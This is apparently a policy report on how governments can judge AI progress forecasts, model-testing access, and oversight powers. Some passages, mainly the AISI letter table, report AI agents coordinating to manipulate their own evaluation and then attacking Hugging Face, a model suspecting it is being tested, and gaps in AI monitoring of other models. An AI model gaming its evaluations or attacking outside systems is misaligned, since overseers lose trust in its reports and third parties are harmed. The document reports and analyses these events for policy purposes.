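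CAISI's public work has leaned towards comparing particular models, often Chinese and American ones, while AISI has put more effort into publishing trends. A comparison shows how a rival's models perform today, but forecasting requires a series of tests on the same scale. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so it can have an interest in the results even if it is independent of developers. Its findings on Chinese models may still be sound, and its joint work with Britain offers some protection against bias.

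The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February, includes scenarios and forecasts but makes no policy recommendations. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led its independent authors, who had input from over 100 specialists in more than 30 countries and kept editorial control. *AI Safety* (2026), a post on a law blog, quotes the report's main finding on coding, that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore at least tripled in a year, which implies a doubling time of at most about seven and a half months.

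The half-hour figure is far below the 12 hours that GO-Science quoted for the same month, mostly because it covers only tasks that models complete "reliably". It is close to METR's 80% horizon for the best models of late 2025, whereas the 12 hours is a 50% horizon. The rest of the difference is due to delay, since Opus 4.6 arrived within days of publication and raised the 80% figure to about 70 minutes.

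The match also suggests that the international experts used METR's measurements, as GO-Science did openly. AISI took its method from METR and checks its results against METR's. None of the three had to rely on a developer's forecast, but all three drew on METR's work. If METR had not found its modelling mistake in March, the error would have passed into GO-Science's scenarios three months later.

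## Developers' forecasts compared with what happened, 2025 and 2026

AISI's trend lines did not predict Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's staff knew what the model could do before anyone outside the company did. By December 2026, enough of the dates in developers' public forecasts had passed to check their accuracy.

The table lists nine of these forecasts. If a forecaster gave a range, the table uses the last date in it, so an error of 12 means the event came 12 months after that date. Grok is the chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

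| Forecast | Last date allowed | What happened | Months too early | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2024: Grok 3 at the end of the year | 31 December 2024 | Release on 17 February 2025 | 1.5 | Anyone |
| Demis Hassabis, early 2025: Google DeepMind might be 18 months from solving a Millennium Prize Problem | Mid to late 2026 | OpenAI published a solution on 8 September 2026 | About 0 for AI in general, though a rival did it | Anyone |
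| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | 31 March 2027 | Not yet due | | Partly outsiders |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | 10 September 2025 | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 | 12 | Only Anthropic |
| Musk, April 2025: Grok 3.5 "next week" | Early May 2025 | It never came out, and Grok 4 followed on 9 July | 2, counting Grok 4 | Anyone |
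| Sam Altman of OpenAI, June 2025: systems that find new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | 31 December 2026 | The Navier–Stokes solution | 0 | Anyone |
| Musk, June 2025: Grok 4 just after 4 July | Early July 2025 | Release on 9 July | 0 | Anyone |
| Musk, August 2025: Grok 5 before the end of the year | 31 December 2025 | Still to come in November 2026 | More than 10 | Anyone |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had one | 0 | Only OpenAI |

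Of the eight forecasts that have come due, four were about right and four were too early. The average error is a little over three months, and it will grow until Grok 5 is released. These are well-known forecasts, not a random sample, so a different eight could give a different average.

Musk was predicting when his own company would release its products, which should be the easiest thing for a chief executive to forecast. He moved Grok 5 from the end of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then missed that date too. In November 2026 the International Business Times UK reported that he expected it to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. But his date for Grok 4, given less than two weeks ahead, was accurate to within days. Although Grok 3.5 was an exception, an official could reasonably trust his dates for releases a week away, but should put little weight on his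 dates for releases a year away.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei's forecast has the largest error that anyone can calculate, and the size of the error depends on what counts as code. On 10 March 2025, he said of AI writing 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, a forecast that cannot be scored because of the word "may". He did not say whose code he meant. Nobody has the figures to judge the forecast for all the world's programmers, so the most charitable reading is that he meant his own company.

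Seven months later, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, checked the forecast on that reading. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI wrote about 90% of the finished code on a minority of Anthropic's teams and nearer 50% across the company. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and then, when pressed, that it was true "on many teams". Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood Research pointed out that he had an incentive to suggest both that he had been right and that AI was moving fast.

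In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A footnote explains that executives had been quoting 90% or more because they also counted scripts and experimental code. The September figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

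The error is 12 months if the September figure marks when AI passed 90%, and eight or nine months if AI passed it soon after May. Redwood Research thought that, counting every throwaway script, the share was already closer to 90% than to 50% in the autumn of 2025, which would make the error a few months at most. Even a forecast about one company, checked against that company's own records, can therefore look nearly right or badly wrong depending on which code is counted and when AI is taken to have passed 90%.

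The critic also predicted that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the original forecast. On the published figures, it took between 14 and 18. His prediction was much closer than Amodei's, but he had seven more months of evidence, and he too was probably a little early.

### A forecast written for the White House

On 6 March 2025, four days before that talk, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its advice on a national plan for AI. Anthropic told officials that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined the term by four properties:

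- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- the ability to use every interface that a person doing digital work has
- the ability to reason alone through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks
- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and machine tools through digital connections

The company's summary gives no probability. Amodei was more careful with the think tank's audience, telling them he was 70 or 80 percent confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would come in two years, three, or "maybe four". The earliest date in that range, March 2027, is about the latest date in the advice to the White House. Anthropic had cited his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as the source of its date, but the essay says only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The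 government, the reader most likely to act on the forecast, therefore received the most confident version of it.

The forecast is not yet due, and the results so far are mixed. In mathematics, AI has already done work that any prize committee would notice, and METR's tests show models completing tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Performance across "most disciplines" and on work lasting weeks is much harder to judge, because no standard test exists for either. In November 2026 Anthropic said it was close to its own threshold for drastically faster AI progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company may well be right, but it set the threshold and holds the measurements. A government that wanted to score the forecast in April 2027 should choose the tests and the judges now, before anyone knows which choice would favour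 the company.

### OpenAI marks its own work

OpenAI gave its forecast in an October 2025 livestream. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports two targets, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman warned that the company might "totally fail". OpenAI's forecast was better practice than Anthropic's advice to the White House because it combined dates with an open admission of doubt, though Altman gave no probability.

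On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research "under human direction", including tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and says that OpenAI reached the goal "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the target, defined it, measured its own progress and judged the result.

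Much of the published evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than \$600 of computing a day on them, and experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. Heavy use suggests that agents are useful, but a company with a lot of computing power and a public target would probably see heavy use anyway. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period.

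To measure what agents achieved, a program sorted tasks by how long a person would need for them and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that agents did very little of the high-level planning. These findings are consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, but they show how much the agents depended on that direction.

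Some support comes from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who says in The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. He said this before the deadline, and as an employee he is not an independent source. Outside testers could not have settled the matter, because METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours and the definition is stated in days.

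Only the companies can confirm the outcomes of the Amodei and OpenAI forecasts, and some of their statements are more reliable than others. A wrong remark in an interview carries no penalty. A prospectus is better evidence, since American law lets investors sue a company over false statements in one. Even so, Anthropic's prospectus warns that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the securities regulator has not passed judgment on its accuracy.

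### Which way each side errs

Developers' forecasts were either too early or on time, while independent forecasters mostly erred by predicting progress too late, as their tournament scores showed. On the MATH benchmark, the 2021 forecasts were at least two and a half years too late, a bigger error than any in the table, but the crowd's forecasts for 2025 were much closer.

The two records partly cover different kinds of forecast. The outsiders' worst errors concerned what AI would be able to do, which the developers forecast well. Hassabis's date for a Millennium Prize Problem was right to within a few months, whereas the median expert on the LEAP panel gave such an event only a 20% chance by 2030. Altman's forecast of "new insights" in 2026 also came true, although the phrase is loose enough that a lesser result might have counted. The developers' errors concerned how soon a company would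 finish a product and how soon its staff would hand over their work. Outsiders made the same mistake in their forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture.

Developers have also underestimated AI. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", but that he was not sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of a year or two is modest in a ten-year forecast but critical for a minister deciding next year's budget.

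### How to use a biased forecast

A source with a predictable bias can still be very useful. Statisticians combine forecasts in two steps. They subtract each source's average past error, and they then give each source a weight of $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the errors that remain after the subtraction. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two forecasts and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their average past errors (forecast minus outcome), the combined forecast is

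$$\hat{x} = \frac{(x_1-b_1)/\sigma_1^2 + (x_2-b_2)/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

In a hypothetical example, a developer forecasts that a capability is 12 months away. Its past forecasts were 6 months too early on average, so the corrected forecast is 18 months. Independent forecasters, whose past forecasts were neither early nor late on average, predict 30 months.

| | Forecast | Average past error | Corrected forecast | $\sigma$ | $1/\sigma^2$ | Share of the weight |
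|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 12 months | −6 | 18 months | 6 | 1/36 | 80% |
| Independent forecasters | 30 months | 0 | 30 months | 12 | 1/144 | 20% |

The combination is 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 30, or 20.4 months. Without the correction it would be 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 30, or 15.6 months.

The biased developer gets four times as much weight as the unbiased outsiders because an official can correct an error that is the same every time, but not errors that vary from one forecast to the next. If the errors of the two sources are unrelated and the developer has weight $w$, the variance of the combined forecast is $w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$. This is smallest when $w = \sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, which here is 144/180, or 80%.

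The combined forecast has a $\sigma$ of $1/\sqrt{1/36+1/144}$, or about 5.4 months, which is smaller than either source's. An official can use it to turn the forecast date into a probability. If a testing laboratory takes 18 months to build and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the capability arrives before the laboratory is ready is about one in three. That probability is more useful to a finance ministry than a date, and it shows how uncertain the forecast is.

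In practice, an official would also correct the independent forecasters' estimates for past errors. If they had predicted dates 6 months too late on average, their 30-month forecast would become 24 months and the combined forecast 19.2 months.

### What spoils the method

The correction depends on a record of past forecasts, which is very short. With three past forecasts and a $\sigma$ of 6 months, the average error of −6 months has a 95% interval from about −21 to +9, so an official could not be sure that the developer was biased towards early dates. With 16 forecasts, the interval would shrink to roughly −9 to −3. For the two forecasts in the table that only the company can confirm, the errors were 12 months and zero, so the average of 6 months describes neither.

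It is also unclear how to correct a developer's forecasts for past error. Amodei forecast a wait of up to 6 months, and the actual wait was up to 18. An official might correct his next forecast by adding 12 months or by tripling it, which would turn 24 months into 36 or 72. Several forecasts of different lengths would show which correction fits better, but nobody has them.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Its prospectus says that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much in the third quarter as in 2024. The two figures probably measure different things, since one describes a typical engineer's merged code and the other an average of "contributions". Otherwise, output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. In TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman explains that he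 would rather set his own definition of a milestone, an automated AI researcher, than look for a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone.

A developer can also redefine a goal before its deadline. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that the company retreated from its goal of a fully autonomous researcher by 2028 to a "tandem" of people and machines. The change may be wise, but it means OpenAI could miss the goal it set in October 2025 and still announce in March 2028 that it had met its goal, as redefined.

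Developers can also make their own forecasts come true. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, citing MIT Technology Review, says that OpenAI refocused its whole research operation on the goal. Anthropic can raise the share of code that Claude writes by encouraging its engineers to use Claude for everything, and Redwood Research suspected that part of that share came from staff trying out their own product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan centered on AI that builds better AI, backed by commitments to buy roughly \$800 billion of computing power. A forecast with that much money behind it deserves more weight than an opinion. If it came true, that would show that the company can carry out a plan, but an official should not take it as evidence that the company can foresee things outside its control, such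 as what rivals will do or how many jobs AI will replace.

Developers can also delay a capability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Governments can delay capabilities too, and if they do so because a developer warned them, the warning will look too early when someone compares it with what happened.

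A correction to developers' forecasts may stop working if developers know about it. If a ministry always adds 6 months to a company's date, a company that wants the ministry to plan for 12 months can simply say 6. The ministry can discourage this by publishing each company's forecasting record, so that exaggeration damages the company's reputation. It can also prefer forecasts that the company has to make for other reasons, such as ordering chips.

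Finally, the weights assume that the two sources err independently. That assumption can easily fail, as it did with Dan Mayland's forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems, which rested largely on Hassabis's remark. In the invented example, if the outsiders' errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's, the best weight for the outsiders would be zero, and the combined forecast would be the developer's 18 months. A state that wants to correct a developer's forecast therefore needs forecasters who use different evidence, such as the state's own tests, and not just forecasters with a different employer.

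### Industry influence on policy

Bias correction can adjust a numerical forecast, but it cannot correct for developers' influence on which questions officials ask. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) studied this influence in the United States in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. They asked what capture would look like, who was trying to achieve it and how.

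| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or deciding which problems get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, through research funding and jobs | 10 |
| Management of the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, when officials defer to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

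The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent research funding, and stricter rules on transparency and ethics. The study reports the beliefs of 17 experts, who may be right that lobbying happens but wrong about how much it changes. It is still useful for forecasting, because the channel of influence they mentioned most often, agenda-setting, is the one a forecast works through. If a government accepts a forecast of "powerful AI by early 2027", that forecast shapes its agenda before anyone drafts a law.

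Anthropic's submission combined its forecast with six requests, including government testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027. When the White House published its plan in July, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its own response. But Anthropic had reason to claim credit, and other companies had also asked for faster permits and more power. Anthropic considered the plan weakest on export controls and on transparency for developers. That month the administration had cleared the way for Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, although Anthropic had specifically asked for controls on that chip. So Anthropic got the most where it wanted the same things as the rest of the industry and the president. Its early date for powerful AI evidently did not persuade the White House to accept the requests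 that would cost other companies money.

A company's message can also vary with its audience. In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Commission the year before against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk, while Altman was publicly calling for global regulation of AI. Both positions may have been sincere, since a company can want rules for future systems but not for current ones. Still, an official who heard only one position would have misjudged the company.

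Academic capture matters because a state would look to universities for independent forecasters. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that about 70% of new doctoral graduates in AI went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Academics therefore increasingly study models they could not build, often with money or computing power from the companies that did, though these figures do not show that this support has compromised anyone's judgment.

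### Europe asks developers to forecast

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring developers to make forecasts. Its AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those obligations. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand interested parties, including the developers. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show the regulator that they comply in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

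That chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, a company defines risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond its current models. It must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on surveys and on forecasts it makes jointly with other developers.

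The duty improves on chief executives' interviews because it requires a company to give a date tied to a written definition and to explain its reasoning. Allowing joint forecasts is a weakness, because companies that pool their estimates will tend to make the same mistakes.

The code does not require anyone to compare last year's estimate with this year's model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives each company's framework and can ask questions about it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least once a year and, in many cases, to bring in outside evaluators, but the evaluators test models and safeguards rather than past estimates. The public may never see the estimates, because the code requires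 companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where that helps to reduce the risks.

The AI Office could score developers' forecasts itself with little effort. Five companies forecasting four risks would supply 20 dated estimates a year. Within two years, that would be a longer record of such forecasts than anyone has now. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety framework, and it released the model with that rating soon afterwards. If OpenAI had given the AI Office an estimate a year earlier of when it would reach that level, an official could now calculate the error.

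The company also decides when its model has crossed a tier, so it could be grading its own forecast, much as OpenAI did with the research intern. The AI Act lets the Commission run its own evaluations of a model. If the AI Office scored a developer's forecast against its own tests, that would be the first kind of forecast where someone other than the developer determined the result.

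## Access to models and to company data in 2026

A government needs access to a company's model to score the company's forecast against the government's own tests. The European Commission can legally demand that access, but AISI has no such right under British law, and in September 2026 it lost access that it had held for nearly three years.

### The dispute over AISI's access

Developers have voluntarily let AISI test models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share anything, and that only new legislation would change that. The voluntary arrangement worked well enough in April, when AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic's announcement.

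Anthropic did not give AISI the later Mythos 5.1. The company's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access. After the Financial Times reported the omission, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security".

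The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Burnham had met President Trump at the United Nations two days before Politico's report. Bloomberg also reported that the US government had stopped Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

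On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again show AISI their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the reversal. By then, AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's request, so the White House needed no statute. AISI had always needed the companies' consent, and now it needed Washington's as well. A British minister who had planned around AISI's trend lines had been relying on both the companies and Washington, either of which could cut off the data without breaking a legally enforceable promise.

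### What a gap does to a trend line

A 17-day delay in access matters little in itself. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 9% in 17 days. A tester who gets a model late can still plot it at its true release date, so the delay doesn't change the fitted line.

A model that testers never receive distorts a forecast more, because the points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. Suppose four models come out six months apart, and the longest tasks they can complete take a skilled person 1, 2, 4 and 32 hours. A tester with access to only the first three calculates a doubling time of 6 months. With all four, the best-fitting line gives 3.75 months. For a year after the fourth release, the first line predicts tasks of 32 hours and the second predicts tasks of about 190 hours.

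The missing models are also unlikely to be typical. Governments and companies restrict a model because it is unusually capable, so restrictions remove the most capable models from the data and make progress look slower than it is.

A growing delay has a similar effect. Suppose task length doubles every four months for two years, while the time a company keeps its models to itself rises from zero to six months. A tester who dates each model by its release sees six doublings in 30 months instead of 24 and reports a doubling time of five months. This may already be happening. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on AISI's latest warning, says that companies now use their strongest models internally for months before any state tester sees them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be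 explained by one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

### What a state can measure without asking

Some evidence reaches a government whether or not developers cooperate. It comes at different times, and each kind can mislead.

| Evidence | What it reveals | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How much computing power companies are adding | Months before anyone trains a model on the chips | Chips also serve customers, and companies rent them across borders |
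| Data centre power | Where the largest training runs could take place, and how large they could be | A year or more before a site opens | A site may run customers' requests or stand half empty |
| Released models | What customers can do now | From the day of release, but months after the company's own staff | Safeguards hide some abilities, and the developer can close the tester's account |
| Open-weight models | What anybody can do, and roughly what closed models could do earlier | On hacking, 4 to 7 months after the closed models | The lag changes, and open models may have learned from closed ones |

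Chip sales are the earliest signal of future AI capabilities. A few companies design nearly all the chips used for the largest models, and they publish their revenue every quarter. Governments also have customs records, and the US government has export licence records. But the number of chips sold doesn't show what the buyer will do with them, and better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of chips.

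Power is harder to hide, because a large data centre needs planning permission, a grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. It also allows a rough calculation. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, uses about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of cooling and networking is included, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 of them. Each performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a training run achieves perhaps a third of that. Over 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds, the site could carry out

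$$71{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 7.8\times10^{6} \approx 2\times10^{26}$$

operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ and California's law starts at $10^{26}$, so an official with only the electricity figure could tell that this site was able to produce a model covered by both. Newer chips do more with the same power, which makes the estimate low. The calculation cannot show whether the company trained anything there. And power is a poor guide to dates, since two companies with equal sites can be a year apart.

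A government can buy an account to test released models, like any other customer. It still needs the company's consent, because the company can refuse to sell to it and the terms may forbid the tests that matter most. The bigger problem is that this access comes late. A released model shows what the company was willing to sell, which for hacking may be much less capable than what it has.

Evaluators can run open-weight models without an account, but these models trail the best closed ones. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, staff gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which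 was nearly seven months older. In AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

Such a lag can be turned into an estimate of the closed frontier. If open models can complete tasks of length $h$, trail by $g$ months, and task length doubles every $d$ months, closed models should manage about

$$h \times 2^{g/d}$$

With $d$ at 4.7 months and $g$ between 4 and 7 months, that is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. A country without access to closed models could therefore make a rough estimate for them at little cost. AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network cost \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and \$85 with Opus 4.5.

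The weakness is that measuring the lag $g$ requires testing closed models. If access ends, the estimate goes out of date, and nobody without access can tell by how much. AISI cautions that its result does not show whether open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The result covers only hacking, and AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because there are few of them.

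Another difficulty is that developers of open models can train them on the answers of stronger closed models, a technique called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the Chinese model Kimi K3 does much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. If so, an open model's score partly measures how well its developers copied closed models, and open models could suddenly fall further behind if the American companies found a way to prevent distillation.

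Governments can also observe what attackers do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). This information didn't come from developers, but it is available only after the harm has occurred, and part of the rise may reflect investigators now looking for AI in every case.

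### Legal powers to demand more

The three jurisdictions with the most influence over developers have very different powers.

| | Can it demand information? | Can it demand a model to test? | Does it reach models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, from developers that sell in Europe | Yes | Barely |
| California | Yes, a fixed list of reports | No | Yes, through summaries that the company writes |
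| US federal government | No general power, though Congress can issue subpoenas | No general power | Only by agreement or subpoena |

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used or will use more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission can request documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The models forecasters would most like to see, those a company uses only to build their successors, might therefore never be open to the Commission.

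California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on what companies report about themselves. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. No other law described here requires this. State officials cannot run the models themselves, and the law caps penalties at \$1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. It also protects staff who report serious dangers, which may be its most useful provision for anyone who doubts a company's summary.

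In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not replaced it with a statute, and the Commerce Department's testing centre works through agreements with companies. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. The federal government's influence goes well beyond its formal powers, as AISI discovered in September.

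Congress could do more with the powers it has. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants it to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about how AI is affecting the company's research. The OTA's board also once had the power to issue subpoenas.

Britain does the most testing but has the least law, and AISI has not asked for more. The day after the reported reversal, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, though it observed that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This position is tactful, since AISI needs developers' invitations, but it leaves AISI with no right to see models during development, when it thinks the risks begin.

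### The letter to the prime minister

In late November AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page warning about that stage, focused on the use of AI to do AI research. AISI's *Technical primer*, published alongside, distinguishes the automation of AI research from recursive self-improvement, which newspapers tend to merge. Automation means that companies hand more and more of the work to AI agents, which is already happening, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. Recursive self-improvement is the full version, which needs no human intervention. AISI is uncertain how far and how fast companies will go from one to the other, and sees reasons why progress could slow.

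De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development as a result. They wrote that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Their most important point for forecasters, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, was that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

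The letter gives no date or probability, so nobody will be able to score it. It is closer to a scan than a forecast, but it makes several claims about the present that someone could check.

| Claim | Who supplied the evidence | Could a state have found it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubled every eight months, then in under five, and the newest models are improving faster still | AISI | Yes, with access to the models |
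| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs | AISI | Yes, with access to the model |
| When Astra checked another model's conduct, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could read that model's reasoning | AISI | Yes, with access to both models' records |
| About 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated for five days in July to manipulate their own evaluation, and some 700 then attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI and the victim | The attack, but not what led to it |
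| Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on an internal platform, and people read about 50 of the 100,000 records that a monitoring program flags | Anthropic | No |
| An OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day in January | OpenAI | No |
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August | Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, from Anthropic's records | No |

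With access to the models, AISI could have established most of the upper half, which shows that AI is getting better at hacking and that people are finding it harder to supervise. The claim that AI is speeding up AI research, which made the letter newsworthy, rests almost entirely on the lower half. AISI had to get those figures from two companies and an outside reviewer to whom one of them had given access.

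OpenAI's figure is the easiest to misread. Hours of agents' work measure activity, and if they are hours of running time, a slower agent would raise the total. The company also valued its agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay excluding shares, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. That comparison depends on the price OpenAI puts on its own computing power, and it leaves out shares, which are a large part of what such researchers earn. Still, agents' work per researcher has risen roughly twelvefold since January, which is too much to be an accounting artifact. According to ai-monitor, agents also finish without help nearly half of the research tasks that last several hours.

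### How Burnham used it

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and took it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, on 30 November. He read out the cautious sentence, including its uncertainty (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He then went further than his advisers and said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

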